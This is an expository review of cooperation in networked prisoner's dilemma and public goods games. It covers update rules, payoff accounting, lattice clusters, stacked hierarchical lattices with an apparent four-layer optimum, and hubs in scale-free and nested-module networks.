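# Hierarchy and community structure in networked prisoner's dilemma and public goods games

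## The games, the networks and how strategies spread

Evolutionary game theory studies how behaviours spread through a population when the success of each behaviour depends on what others do. Szabó and Fáth (2007), in *Evolutionary games on graphs*, a long review for physicists, date the field's real start to two books of the early 1980s, John Maynard Smith's *Evolution and the Theory of Games* and Robert Axelrod's *The Evolution of Cooperation*. Each player follows a fixed strategy, collects payoffs from games with others, and occasionally copies the strategy of another player, usually one who is doing better. Classical game theory instead assumes that players work out their best move.

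A cooperator gives up something so that others gain, while a defector takes the gain and gives up nothing. A population that mixes freely ends up with only defectors, so researchers have long tried to explain how cooperation persists. When players occupy a network and interact only with their neighbours, the players they are linked to, cooperators can cluster and mostly meet each other. How much this helps depends on the network's structure. A large literature, whose results at first seem contradictory, examines two features of that structure, communities and hierarchy. Communities are groups with many links inside and few to the outside. Hierarchy is a word that researchers use for at least three different structures.

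### Three games

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Mutual cooperation gives each player 1, and mutual defection gives each 0. If only one defects, the defector gets b, the temptation to defect, which is greater than 1, and the cooperator gets 0. In the textbook version, the exploited cooperator gets less than 0. Vukov and Szabó (2005), in *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma game on hierarchical lattices*, set that payoff to 0, as most lattice studies have done since Martin Nowak and Robert May's work in the early 1990s. This leaves b as the only payoff to vary.

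In the donation game, a cooperator incurs a cost c to give its partner a larger benefit B. A defector does neither.

| Payoff to a player | Prisoner's dilemma | Example, b = 1.5 | Donation game | Example, B = 3, c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 1 | 1 | B − c | 2 |
| Cooperates against a defector | 0 | 0 | −c | −1 |
| Defects against a cooperator | b | 1.5 | B | 3 |
| Both defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

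The two games are closely related but not equivalent. Adding c to every payoff of the donation game and dividing by B gives 1 for mutual cooperation, 0 for cooperating with a defector, 1 + c/B for defecting against a cooperator and c/B for mutual defection. A high benefit-to-cost ratio B/c therefore corresponds to a temptation just above 1. In the donation game, a player who switches to defection gains c whatever the partner does, a property known as equal gains from switching. In the other game, with payoffs 1, 0, b and 0 in the same order, the player gains b − 1 against a cooperator and nothing against a defector.

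The public goods game extends the problem to groups. Each cooperator puts 1 into a common pot, which is multiplied by the enhancement factor r and shared equally among all members, including defectors. With five players and r = 3, if everyone contributes, the pot grows to 15 and each player receives 3, a net gain of 2. If one player defects, the pot grows to 12 and everyone receives 2.4, so the defector gains 2.4 and each contributor gains 1.4. A contribution of 1 returns only r/5 = 0.6 to the player who made it. A player therefore earns more by defecting whenever r is smaller than the group size, even though everyone gains from full cooperation whenever r exceeds 1. On a network, modellers usually form one group from each player and its neighbours, so a player with four neighbours takes part in five games.

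### When everyone meets everyone

Suppose that a share x of the population cooperates and that each player plays k prisoner's dilemmas with partners drawn at random. A cooperator earns kx on average and a defector bkx. With four games, half the population cooperating and b = 1.5, the cooperator earns 2 and the defector 3. In the donation game the averages are k(Bx − c) and kBx, so the defector earns kc more. In both games defectors earn more whenever x is above zero, so any rule that favours the strategies of high earners moves players from cooperation to defection until no cooperator remains. Raising B does not help, because cooperators and defectors receive the larger benefit equally often. Cooperation can last only if cooperators meet other cooperators more often than defectors meet cooperators.

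### Four ways of copying

Outcomes on a network depend heavily on the rule players use to change strategy. In the formulas below, U is a player's own payoff and V is a neighbour's.

The simplest rule is to copy the neighbour who earned most, which *Topological traps in evolutionary games* (2026) calls unconditional imitation. After each round, each player switches to that neighbour's strategy, but only if the neighbour's payoff, V, is strictly larger than the player's own, U. A small payoff difference has the same effect as a large one. The rule involves no chance, so two runs from the same starting arrangement are identical.

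A gentler rule makes the chance of copying proportional to the payoff difference. The player picks one neighbour at random and copies it with probability

(V − U)/Φ if V is larger than U, and 0 otherwise.

Dividing by Φ keeps the probability of copying at or below 1. In the prisoner's dilemma above, Φ can be b times the number of links held by the better-connected of the two players. If both have four links and b = 1.5, then Φ = 6, and a player with payoff 1.5 copies a neighbour with payoff 3 a quarter of the time. Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2009), in *Evolutionary game theory*, call this the replicator rule because in a large, freely mixing population it reproduces the replicator equation, the standard equation of the field.

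Physicists mostly use a noisy rule, which they name after the Fermi function of statistical physics. Again the player picks a neighbour at random, but copies it with probability

1 / (1 + exp[(U − V)/K]).

K is the noise, and its inverse is the selection strength. At K = 0.5, the player with payoff 1.5 copies the neighbour with payoff 3 about 95% of the time. The richer player copies the poorer one about 5% of the time, which cannot happen under copying the best or proportional copying. As K approaches 0 such errors vanish, and at very large K every decision is close to a coin toss. In a freely mixing population, the share of cooperators falls at any finite noise. Szabó, Vukov and Szolnoki (2005), in *Phase diagrams for an evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma game on two-dimensional lattices*, worked out that under this rule the share changes at the rate −x(1 − x) tanh[kx(b − 1)/2K].

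In death-birth updating, a rule from biology, a player chosen at random dies and its neighbours compete to fill the empty place. Each succeeds with a probability proportional to F = 1 + δP, where P is its payoff and δ is the selection strength. If the empty place has one cooperating neighbour with payoff 2 and three defecting neighbours with payoff 0, and δ = 0.1, the cooperator fills it with probability 1.2/4.2, or 29%, compared with 25% without selection. In *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure*, Allen, Lippner and colleagues (2016) also interpret the rule socially: a random individual decides to revise its strategy and copies a neighbour, with higher earners more likely to be copied. The individual's own payoff has no effect on the choice. Players two steps apart therefore compete with each other, and a cooperator who helps a neighbour does not directly help its rival for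 the next vacancy. Roca and colleagues use the same name for a variant in which the player can also keep its own strategy, so results for "death-birth" do not always refer to the same rule.

### Adding up payoffs or averaging them

A player with many neighbours plays many games. Researchers either add up the player's earnings from these games (accumulated payoff) or average them (averaged payoff). When all players have the same number of neighbours, k, the choice changes only the scale of the payoffs. Maciejewski, Fu and Hauert (2014), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Populations with Heterogenous Structures*, show that accumulated payoffs then have the same effect as averaged payoffs with selection k times as strong.

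On uneven networks, the choice between accumulated and averaged payoffs can reverse who copies whom. Suppose a cooperator with 20 neighbours, half of them cooperators, is linked to a defector with only two neighbours, both cooperators. With b = 1.5, their accumulated payoffs are 10 and 3, so the defector tends to copy the cooperator. Their averaged payoffs are 0.5 and 1.5, so the cooperator tends to copy the defector. Averaging can thus remove the advantage that well-connected players, or hubs, otherwise give to cooperation, as Maciejewski and colleagues stress. Adding a constant to all payoffs, which links the donation game to the prisoner's dilemma, is also no longer harmless when payoffs accumulate on an uneven network, because players with more links collect the constant more often.

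### Clusters of cooperators on a lattice

The standard test case is the square lattice, where each player occupies a site on a grid and plays with either the four nearest players or all eight surrounding ones. A single row, in which each player has two neighbours, shows why the second dimension matters. Where a block of cooperators meets a block of defectors, the last cooperator has one cooperating neighbour and earns 1, while the adjacent defector earns b. The border therefore moves only towards the cooperators, until none remain.

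On a square lattice with four neighbours, a cooperator on a straight border has three cooperating neighbours and earns 3. The defector opposite touches one cooperator and earns b, so the cooperators advance. But where the border is ragged, a defector in a notch touches two cooperators and earns 2b, while a cooperator on a corner has two cooperating neighbours and earns 2. How cooperation fares on the lattice depends on the balance between these two situations, and noise does so much damage because it roughens borders.

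Nowak and May (1992) had all players simultaneously copy the highest scorer in their neighbourhood. In the version they studied most closely, players played against their eight neighbours and themselves. Each member of a two-by-two block of cooperators then earns 4, and a defector next to the block earns at most 2b, so the block grows if b is below 2. Clusters of defectors can grow once b exceeds 1.8. Between these values, both kinds of cluster keep expanding, colliding and breaking up, but according to the survey *Necessity and Chance*, the share of cooperators fluctuates around 0.318 for almost all starting arrangements.

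Blocks of cooperators can also be stable. *Topological traps in evolutionary games* reports earlier analytical work showing that, if players do not play themselves, defectors cannot invade a rectangular block of at least three by three cooperators for b between 5/3 and 8/3. Every cooperator on the rim touches an interior cooperator who earns 8, whereas the best-placed defector outside touches three cooperators and earns 3b. As long as 3b is below 8, the rim cooperators copy the interior ones and keep cooperating. The block does not grow either, because the defectors alongside it see rim cooperators who earn 5, which is less than 3b when b exceeds 5/3.

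Much of this depends on deterministic updating. Szabó and Tőke (1998), in *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma game on a square lattice*, let players update their strategies one at a time, in random order, with the noisy rule. With eight neighbours and self-play, the temptation at which cooperators died out fell from about 2 in the deterministic game to below 1.4. With four neighbours and self-play, at K = 0.1, cooperators survived up to b = 1.8472. Near that threshold they lived in scattered colonies that drifted, merged, split and sometimes vanished.

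Cooperators survive over a much smaller range of b in Vukov and Szabó's baseline. On a square lattice with four neighbours, averaged payoffs and noise of 0.02, they die out once the temptation b exceeds 1.0285, about 3% above the reward for cooperating. This noise corresponds to 0.08 with accumulated payoffs, close to the 0.1 in Szabó and Tőke's run, and the lattice and copying rule are the same. Nearly all of the difference between the thresholds of 1.85 and 1.03 must therefore come from self-play, which gives every cooperator an extra 1 per round and every defector nothing. Comparing thresholds across papers requires checking whether each model includes self-play.

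The threshold also changes with the noise, in a way that depends on the fine structure of the network. Szabó and colleagues compared three lattices on which everyone has four neighbours. On the square lattice, without self-play, the threshold peaks at a noise of about 0.32 (accumulated payoffs) and falls back towards 1 when noise is very low or very high. On the Kagome lattice, a pattern of triangles that share corners, it is highest without noise, at b = 1.5, and falls as noise rises. The third lattice is made of groups of four in which everyone is linked to everyone else and has one link outside the group. It behaves almost exactly like the square lattice, and cooperators vanish as the noise goes to zero. One likely reason is that a defector who gets into a tight group can exploit everyone in it. Overlapping triangles seem to help cooperation here, but closed groups do little for it, so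 it isn't safe to assume that communities favour cooperation simply because they are dense.

Roca and colleagues give the clearest example of a dispute caused by different copying rules. Nowak and May had found that lattices help cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Hauert and Doebeli reported in 2004 that lattices often hinder it in the snowdrift game, which was odd because that game is a milder dilemma, in which cooperating is the better answer to a defector. But Nowak and May had used copying the best, while Hauert and Doebeli had used proportional copying. Roca and colleagues ran both games under both rules, on a lattice where each player had eight neighbours, and found that the two games behaved alike under the same rule. The lattice helped cooperation up to a temptation of about 1.7 when players copied the best, but only up to about 1.15 when they copied in proportion.

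### Three measures of success

Most simulation studies report the long-run share of cooperators. Vukov and Szabó, for example, started with half the players cooperating, let a population of roughly 100,000 to a million settle for between 2,000 and 50,000 rounds, and averaged the share over the next 16,000. A finite population must eventually end up with a single strategy, because copying cannot bring back a lost one. But as Szabó and Fáth note, the time this takes grows so fast with population size that a large simulation normally stops long before it happens.

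Mathematical studies usually use the fixation probability, which is the chance that a single cooperator, placed at random among defectors, spreads cooperation to the whole population. If payoffs did not affect how strategies spread, this chance would be 1/N in a population of N players, or 1% for 100 players. Selection favours cooperation if it raises the chance above 1/N. On a network where some players have more neighbours than others, the chance depends on where the cooperator starts, and 1/N is the baseline for the average over all starting positions.

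In the donation game, the critical benefit-to-cost ratio, (B/c)*, is the value of B/c above which the fixation probability exceeds 1/N when selection is weak. For death-birth updating on a very large network in which everyone has k neighbours, this ratio is k, so with four neighbours the benefit must be more than four times the cost. Other networks need longer calculations, which Allen and colleagues reduced to a set of linear equations. Some networks have a negative critical ratio, and on these no benefit is large enough for selection to favour cooperation.

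Each measure suits a different range of selection strengths. *The mathematical journey of spatial reciprocity* (Wang, Li and Szolnoki, 2026) gives an example on a lattice of 100 by 100 players with death-birth updating. At a selection strength of 0.01, one strategy soon took over, while at 0.1, cooperators and defectors settled into a lasting mixture. Exact theory mainly covers weak selection on relatively small networks. The calculation becomes too demanding for a laptop at around a thousand players, though the same laptop can easily simulate 160,000.

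The measures can also rank networks in opposite orders. Under weak selection the fixation probability in the donation game is approximately

1/N + δ(αB − βc),

where α and β depend only on the network and the rules. If both are positive, the critical ratio is β/α, but the size of the boost depends on α and β separately. Imagine one network with α = 1 and β = 3, and another with α = 2 and β = 8. Their critical ratios are 3 and 4, so the former looks better. At B = 10 and c = 1, however, the boosts are 7δ and 12δ, and the latter is ahead. McAvoy and Allen (2019), in *Fixation probabilities in evolutionary dynamics under weak selection*, constructed a real case, a pair of networks with 50 players each and accumulated payoffs, in which the network with the higher critical ratio gave a rare cooperator the bigger boost at exactly these values of B and c. The critical ratio tells at what point selection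 begins to favour cooperation, and nothing about how strongly it does so beyond that point.

A strategy can have a high long-run share and still have a low fixation probability. On Nowak and May's lattice, a lone cooperator earns less than the defectors around it and disappears in the next round, so its chance of taking over is zero. But if enough players cooperate at the start, cooperators make up nearly a third of the population in the long run.

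### Communities, modularity and three meanings of hierarchy

A community is a group of players with many links among themselves and few to the rest of the network. Links between players in different communities are inter-community links. The usual measure of how sharply a network divides into communities is its modularity: the share of links that fall inside communities, minus the share that one would expect if links fell at random and each player kept its number of links. For a network with L links in all, it is the sum over communities of

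(links inside the community)/L − (D/2L)²,

where D is the number of links per player, added up over the community's members.

Modularity depends on the number of communities as well as how separate they are. If two groups of five each have all ten possible internal links and a single link joins them, 20 of the 21 links fall inside a group, a share of 0.95. The share expected by chance is 0.50, and modularity is the difference, 0.45. If ten such groups form a ring, with one link from each group to the next, the share of links inside groups falls to 0.91, but the expected share falls to 0.10, so modularity rises to 0.81. The groups are no denser than before, and each has more links to the outside. When cooperation rises with modularity, the cause could therefore be either the number of communities or their separation.

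"Hierarchy" needs more care still, because the "levels" in one study may have nothing in common with those in another.

Hierarchy can mean a stack of layers, or levels, as in an organisation chart, with each player belonging to just one. Vukov and Szabó stacked square lattices, each with a quarter as many players as the one below. A player in a middle layer has four neighbours in its own layer, four "staff members" in the layer below and one "chief" in the layer above.

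Hierarchy can also mean modules within modules. Erzsébet Ravasz and Albert-László Barabási devised a well-known example that starts with five players linked to one another. Four copies of this group surround the original, and their outer members all gain a link to its central player, which makes a module of 25. Repeating the step gives 125 players, then 625, and so on. Here the number of levels is the depth of nesting. The players at the centres of large modules become hubs with far more links than most other players, whereas in the stacked lattices everyone has between five and nine neighbours.

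In other models, the groups that share a public good are nested. For example, a household lies within a village and the village within a region, and each has its own public good. A level here is a size of group, and every player belongs to a group at each level. Players must decide both whether to contribute and to which group.

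## Stacked layers of players and the number of levels

Of the three structures researchers call hierarchies, a stack of layers offers the most direct way to test how many levels are best for cooperation, because a modeller can add a layer on top and leave the rest almost unchanged. Vukov and Szabó did this in their 2005 paper, which looked for the kind of hierarchy that gives a society the highest total income. They first tried a network of nested modules, but cooperation died out on it. They then designed a structure with many links between players of equal rank.

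### How the layers fit together

The structure has Q layers. With Q = 1, it is an ordinary square lattice. With Q = 2, the lattice is divided into two-by-two blocks, and each block has a chief in the second layer. The chiefs also form a square lattice, and each two-by-two block of chiefs can have a chief in a third layer. Each layer wraps around at the edges, so no player sits at a border.

Players in the middle layers have nine neighbours. Those in the bottom layer have only five because they have no staff members below them, and those in the top layer have eight because they have no chief. A two-layer stack has four bottom players for every top player, so the average number of neighbours is (4 × 5 + 8)/5 = 5.6. In a very tall stack, the average approaches 6.

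Chiefs also create triangles of mutually linked players, because two adjacent players in the same block share a chief. A plain square lattice has no triangles. The clustering coefficient is the share of pairs among a player's neighbours that are linked to each other. A bottom player has five neighbours, which make ten pairs, and two of those pairs are linked, so the coefficient is 1/5. It is 1/6 in the middle layers and 1/7 at the top.

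Players copied one another by the same noisy rule as on the single lattice, with averaged payoffs and noise of 0.02. Averaging stops chiefs from benefiting simply by playing more games, but they keep a smaller advantage. A player reconsidering its strategy looks at one randomly chosen neighbour. A bottom player therefore looks at its chief one time in five, while a chief in a middle layer looks at any particular staff member one time in nine. Payoffs aside, a strategy is almost twice as likely to pass from such a chief to a bottom player as the other way.

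### What happened in each layer

The table lists the stacks that Vukov and Szabó simulated and, in the last column, the layer where they found the most cooperation. The averages and the share of players at the bottom follow from how the stacks are built.

| Layers (Q) | Players | Share at the bottom | Average neighbours | Average clustering | Most cooperative layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81,920 | 80.0% | 5.600 | 0.1886 | Top |
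| 3 | 344,064 | 76.2% | 5.905 | 0.1909 | Top |
| 4 | 348,160 | 75.3% | 5.976 | 0.1915 | Top |
| 5 | 349,184 | 75.1% | 5.994 | 0.1916 | Second from top over a wide range of b |
| 6 | 349,440 | 75.0% | 5.999 | 0.1917 | Top, second or third, depending on b |

The bottom layer cooperated least in every stack. With two, three or four layers, the share of cooperators rose steadily from the bottom to the top. With five, the second layer from the top cooperated most over a wide range of b, and the top layer did so only near the threshold at which cooperators die out. With six, the top layer cooperated most over an even narrower range, and for many values of b it cooperated less than the fourth layer from the top. In their abstract, Vukov and Szabó limit the top layer's lead to stacks of fewer than four layers, but in their results and summary they include the four-layer stack.

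The layers are numbered from the top, but the pattern looks simpler when they are counted from the bottom. The most cooperative layer is the fourth from the bottom in the four-layer stack, usually the fourth in the five-layer stack, and the fourth or fifth over much of the range in the six-layer stack. So away from the threshold, adding layers on top leaves the most cooperative layer at roughly the same distance from the bottom.

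Levels of cooperation differ between layers, but cooperation disappears from all of them at the same value of b, because cooperators that survive in any layer can pass their strategy to every other layer. This threshold is 1.0285 on a single lattice and higher with two layers. Each further layer raises it by a smaller amount, and it seems to level off near its value for six layers.

The share of cooperators in the whole population, by contrast, was highest with four layers at almost every value of b in the simulations. It was low in all the stacks, because at least three quarters of the players belong to the bottom layer, which is the least cooperative. For example, if 10% of the players in that layer and 40% of all others cooperated, the overall share would be at most 17.5%.

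Income per game also peaked at four layers, and Vukov and Szabó conclude that a society of this kind is most productive with four levels. This is nearly the same finding as the peak in cooperation, because players earn income only when their partner cooperates. A cooperator then earns 1 and a defector earns b, so when b is only slightly above 1, average income per game is close to the chance that a partner cooperates.

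Cooperators earned more than defectors on average in every layer because they lived in colonies, while most defectors had only defectors as neighbors and earned nothing. Among defectors in the six-layer stack, those in the top two layers earned the most. Vukov and Szabó attribute this to their position directly above the cooperative middle layers, whose members they could exploit.

### Why four layers?

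Vukov and Szabó suggest that the threshold rises with Q because the average number of neighbours and the clustering coefficient do. Both increase with every layer and then level off, as the threshold does. The peak in cooperation at four layers is much harder to explain this way. Having more neighbours can both help and hinder cooperation. Szabó and Szolnoki (2008), in *Cooperation in spatial Prisoner's Dilemma with two types of players*, studied two competing effects of raising the number of neighbours from 4 to 8 and 24. In principle, then, some intermediate number could be best. But between four layers and six, the average rises by only about 0.02 neighbours and the clustering coefficient by 0.0002. Such small changes seem unlikely to turn a rise in cooperation into a fall.

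The large share of players at the bottom does not explain the peak either. It keeps overall cooperation low, but it shrinks slightly with each new layer, which should raise overall cooperation.

The players in the new layers also cannot lower the average much by themselves. A fifth layer adds 1,024 players to a population of 348,160. Even if all of them defected, the overall share of cooperators would fall by less than 0.3 per cent of its value. If the peak is real, the extra layers must change what players far below them do.

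They might do so by shortening the paths between distant players. On a single lattice of 512 by 512 players, two players can be 512 steps apart. With four layers on the same base, a route through the top layer connects any two players in at most 70 steps, and with six layers in at most 26. Shortcuts help colonies of cooperators spread, but they also bring the population closer to free mixing, in which defectors win. These opposing effects could produce a best number of layers, which might depend on the size of the population, but this is only a conjecture. Vukov and Szabó report only one size for each stack, and the top layer of their six-layer stack has only 256 players.

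Another limitation is that only one noise level was used. The baseline threshold of 1.0285 comes from a square lattice at a quarter of the noise level that maximizes its threshold. At that maximizing level, cooperators on the square lattice survive up to a temptation of about 1.1, according to Szabó and Fáth. Changing the noise can therefore raise the threshold considerably without any hierarchy, and part of the benefit of extra layers may be specific to low noise.

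It is also unclear whether more noise would raise or lower cooperation in a stack. Szabó and colleagues conjectured that, as noise approaches zero, cooperation survives only on networks where overlapping triangles form a connected web across the whole population. On such networks noise lowers the threshold, while on most others a moderate amount raises it. *Cooperation in noisy case* extends this work to random networks where each player has four neighbours. On the ordinary random network, noise had much the same effect as on the square lattice, although cooperation was higher because the network has few closed loops.

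The stacked lattices lie between the two types. Their triangles connect each top player with everyone underneath it, forming families of 5 players in a two-layer stack, 85 in a four-layer stack and 1,365 in a six-layer stack, but no triangles connect one family to another. More noise could therefore help some stacks and harm others, and might change the best number of layers.

The simulations also cover only a narrow range of values of the temptation b and one geometry, in which each chief has four staff members. Vukov and Szabó did not locate the stacks' thresholds exactly, because populations take longer to settle the closer b is to them. No later study appears to have rerun the stacked lattices or varied these conditions, so the only evidence for the four-layer optimum is this one set of simulations.

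### Other ways to place influential players

Later models that are also called hierarchical change something other than the number of layers, and they help show which features of a hierarchy matter.

One factor is the pattern of links between ranks. *Evolution of Cooperation on Spatially Embedded Networks* (2012) describes a lattice in which hubs link to the nearest hubs and ordinary players link only to hubs. In a stack, by contrast, four of a bottom player's five neighbours are other bottom players. Cooperation on the lattice was very high in all the games and under all the copying rules studied. In a random version, where hubs made up one sixteenth of the players, cooperation was still much higher than usual but lower than on the regular lattice. Vukov and Szabó concluded from the failure of their nested modules that links between equals are important. The two-rank lattice suggests that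 such links may matter among hubs but be unnecessary among ordinary players.

Sparse links between clusters can also protect cooperators. Peng and Li (2020), in *Organization of cooperation in fractal structures*, built a "hierarchical lattice" by repeatedly replacing links rather than by stacking layers. The first link, between two players, is replaced with a diamond in which two new players are each linked to both original ones. After seven rounds of replacing every link this way, the network has 10,924 players. The oldest players become hubs, and pairs of them connect only through go-betweens with two neighbours each.

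Suppose such a go-between sits between a cluster of cooperators and a cluster of defectors, with b = 1.05. If the go-between cooperates, it earns 1 and the defector next to it earns 1.05. With accumulated payoffs and noise of 0.1, each attempt to pass its strategy to that defector has a 38% chance of success. If the go-between defects, it earns 1.05, while the cooperator next to it may earn 3 from its own cluster. The chance that defection passes into the cluster is then about three in a billion, so cooperation spreads through the go-between far more easily than defection does. In the simulations, nearly all players ended up cooperating at this temptation, whereas cooperators die out at the same value on an ordinary square lattice.

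The barrier depends on players sometimes copying a neighbour who earns less. When Peng and Li ruled this out, the structure no longer helped cooperation. They found a similar benefit on a square lattice after randomly removing up to about half of its links, which leaves compact, sparsely connected clusters but no hubs. The stacked lattices have no comparable barriers, because every bottom player has two links to players in other blocks. Peng and Li did not vary the number of growth steps, so their results don't show how many levels are best.

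*Diversity and critical behavior in prisoner's dilemma game* (2010), another study of the diamond network, reports that cooperation between influential players raised the overall level of cooperation, but the results also jumped abruptly at b = 2. The jump came from the network's regular construction and did not occur on real-world networks. This is a reason for caution about regular structures in general, and the peak at four layers could likewise be peculiar to the stack's exact geometry.

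Hierarchy can also be a difference in influence between players with the same number of links. *Social hierarchy promotes the cooperation prevalence* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) gives every player on a square lattice a rank between 0 and 1. When players compare payoffs, they inflate those of higher-ranked neighbours and discount those of lower-ranked ones. At the strongest setting, a neighbour who ranks 0.5 higher seems to earn one and a half times its real payoff. The model uses averaged payoffs and noise of 0.025, close to the conditions in the stacked lattices.

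The threshold for cooperation rose almost in proportion to the strength of this effect. High-ranking cooperators survived the early rounds, when defectors exploit scattered cooperators. Clusters of cooperators then grew around these survivors, and low-ranking players later mostly occupied the borders of the clusters. The benefit was greatest when ranks were spread evenly and smallest when only a few players ranked high. By contrast, Liang and colleagues report that in earlier studies of social diversity, a few very privileged players helped most.

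*Restricted connections among distinguished players support cooperation* (Perc, Szolnoki and Szabó, 2008) does report a best number of influential players for cooperation. On its square lattice, a random minority of players pass on their strategy at the normal rate, and the rest do so at a hundredth of that rate. An influential player occasionally tries to pass its strategy to a distant influential player instead of a neighbour. With 12% of players influential and a 3% chance of a long-distance attempt, cooperators stayed in the majority for every temptation up to 2. The best share of influential players fell as the temptation rose.

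Perc and colleagues traced how this happens. An influential defector converts its neighbours to defection and is left with nobody to exploit. An influential cooperator does better as its neighbours start to cooperate, and can eventually convert the impoverished defector from a distance. The new cooperator then converts the defectors around it. For this to work, influential players must not share neighbours, which limits them to about 14% of the population. If there are too few of them, they cannot maintain much cooperation among the rest, and if they contact each other too often, the population behaves as though it mixed freely.

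In the stacked lattices, chiefs make up 20 to 25% of the population, and each has permanent links to four others of its own rank. By the standard of Perc and colleagues, these chiefs are too numerous and have too many connections. But the influential players in Perc and colleagues' model are a hundred times better at spreading a strategy, whereas a chief's advantage is less than twofold, so the comparison shows only that a similar optimum is possible.

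### Hierarchies that form during play

In all these models the hierarchy exists before the game starts. If players can change their links, a hierarchy may form by itself, and researchers can then ask whether it produces cooperation or results from it.

Eguíluz, San Miguel and colleagues (2007), in *Cooperation and emergence of role differentiation in the dynamics of social networks*, started with identical players and random links. Each round, players copied their most successful neighbour. Those who copied a defector could replace their link to that defector with a link to a random player. Defectors therefore tended to lose links, and cooperators gained some of them. Over time, the players fell into three roles. Leaders were high earners whom much of the population imitated. Conformists were cooperators who earned less than some neighbour but kept cooperating. Exploiters were defectors who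 earned more than the average cooperator.

The resulting hierarchy sustained a high level of cooperation but was fragile, since disturbing a leader could set off a cascade of changes in strategies and links across the network. Cooperation in this model did not require tight clustering, which is another reason to doubt that the clustering coefficient explains much about the stacked lattices.

Lee, Holme and Wu (2010), in *Emergent Hierarchical Structures in Multiadaptive Games*, let the temptation change as well. Their 10,000 players stood on a square lattice with fixed local links, and each had one additional link that could lead anywhere. A player who copied a more successful neighbour also moved this free link to the player at the end of that neighbour's free link. After each round, the temptation changed according to

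new b = old b + α(share of cooperators − 1/2).

The idea is that a prosperous society offers more to exploit. With α = 4, a round in which only 10% of players cooperate lowers b by 1.6.

When the starting temptation was no more than about 2, the population settled with half the players cooperating. At 3.5 everyone ended up cooperating, and at 7 everyone defected. In the fully cooperative case, a few players had gained very many links, and a player's clustering coefficient was inversely proportional to their number of links. Some researchers treat this inverse relationship as a sign of nested modules.

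Full cooperation came about only after a high starting temptation had made cooperation collapse almost completely, which drove the temptation b below 1. At that level, a defector facing a cooperator earns less than a cooperator would, so the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma. The surviving cooperators spread while this lasted, helped by a cooperating hub. By the time the temptation had risen again, there were no defectors left to copy. The result therefore gives little support to the idea that hierarchy can sustain cooperation at a high and constant temptation.

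In their first paper, Lee, Holme and Wu stated that cooperation stays at an intermediate level if links cannot change. In a longer paper, *Cooperation, structure and hierarchy in multiadaptive games*, Lee, Holme and Wu (2011) found that random long-distance links that never changed could also lead to full cooperation, and almost always did for starting temptations between 3 and 4. They concluded that the hierarchy is more a result of full cooperation than a condition for it. When everyone cooperates, a player's income is proportional to its number of links, so players with many links attract still more. No large hubs form when everyone defects, because all players earn nothing and links move at random.

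Once hubs exist, however, cooperation depends on them. Lee and colleagues took a fully cooperative population and reversed the strategy of its largest hub every 100 rounds. Each time, the whole population soon followed, switching between full cooperation and full defection. When they instead reversed the strategy of a random player, who usually had few links, cooperation fluctuated around one half. Full cooperation also disappeared when players updated one after another in random order, or when links changed much faster than strategies.

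## Hubs and nested modules in scale-free networks

Lee and colleagues could turn a whole population from cooperation to defection by changing the strategy of its largest hub. Scale-free networks always contain hubs, because most players have a few links and a handful have very many. In 2005, Francisco Santos and Jorge Pacheco reported in *Scale-free networks provide a unifying framework for the emergence of cooperation* that these networks support cooperation exceptionally well. The same year, Vukov and Szabó described in an appendix a scale-free network on which cooperators always died out. It took several later studies to show why the two results are compatible.

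### How a hub spreads cooperation

Santos and Pacheco grew their networks by the Barabási–Albert method. Players join one at a time, each linking to a fixed number of existing players and favouring those with many links. Early players therefore become hubs, and hubs tend to link to one another. Half the players cooperated at the start, payoffs accumulated, and players copied others with a probability proportional to the payoff difference. Cooperators dominated for every temptation b between 1 and 2. On Roca and colleagues' lattice, the same copying rule had helped cooperation only up to a b of about 1.15.

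Suppose that a cooperating hub and a defecting hub, with 50 links each, are neighbours. At b = 1.5, with half of each hub's neighbours cooperating, the defecting hub earns 37.5 and the cooperating hub 25. Both earn far more than the ordinary players around them, who therefore copy them. The cooperating hub gains 1 for each neighbour who switches to cooperation, and the defecting hub loses 1.5 for each neighbour who switches to defection. Once the cooperating hub has 40 cooperating neighbours and the defecting hub only 10, their payoffs are 40 and 15. Each time the defecting hub compares these payoffs, it switches to cooperation with probability (40 − 15)/(1.5 × 50), or one in three. After it switches, the neighbours who had copied its defection soon cooperate too.

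Szolnoki, Perc and Danku (2007), in *Towards effective payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma game on scale-free networks*, show this in a single run at b = 1.5. The last defecting hub switched to cooperation after about 16,000 rounds, and the share of cooperators rose sharply soon afterwards. The decisive comparison comes late because a hub with 50 neighbours compares itself with any one of them only once in 50 attempts.

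Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts (2006) found that a more unequal distribution of links among individuals favoured cooperation in all the social dilemmas they studied. In *Robustness of Cooperation in the Evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma on Complex Networks*, cooperation rose smoothly as the network changed from a random one, where individuals had fairly even numbers of links, to a scale-free one.

### A nested network on which cooperators die out

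The appendix by Vukov and Szabó uses Ravasz and Barabási's network of modules within modules, extended to 15,625 players. Each time four copies join the original module, only the copies' outermost players gain a link to the original's centre. This adds links for 16 players when groups of five become a module of 25, for 64 at the next step, and so on.

The share of players with k links falls roughly as k^−2.161, where 2.161 is 1 + ln 5/ln 4. The average clustering coefficient is about 0.74, compared with 0.19 in the stacked lattices. At the final size, the central player has 5,460 links (4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 + 4,096), while ordinary players have between four and nine.

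Players copied one another using the noisy rule, with averaged payoffs and noise of 0.01, 0.02 or 0.05. Most small groups of cooperators disappeared within about the first 4,000 rounds. The survivors occupied either all five positions in a group whose central player was not also the center of a larger module, or the four outer positions in a group of five.

A single module of 25 shows how such a group keeps cooperating. Suppose one of the outlying groups of five cooperates and everyone else defects, with b = 1.5. Each outer member of the group plays four games with cooperators and one with the defecting hub, so its average payoff per game is 0.8. The hub's average is 0.3, because only four of its 20 links are to cooperators. At a noise of 0.02, a cooperator that compares its payoff with the hub's switches to defection about once in 70 billion comparisons.

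In the full network, many outer members link to several hubs, which lowers their average. A member linked to five defecting hubs averages 0.44. It adopts the same hub's strategy about once in 1,400 attempts.

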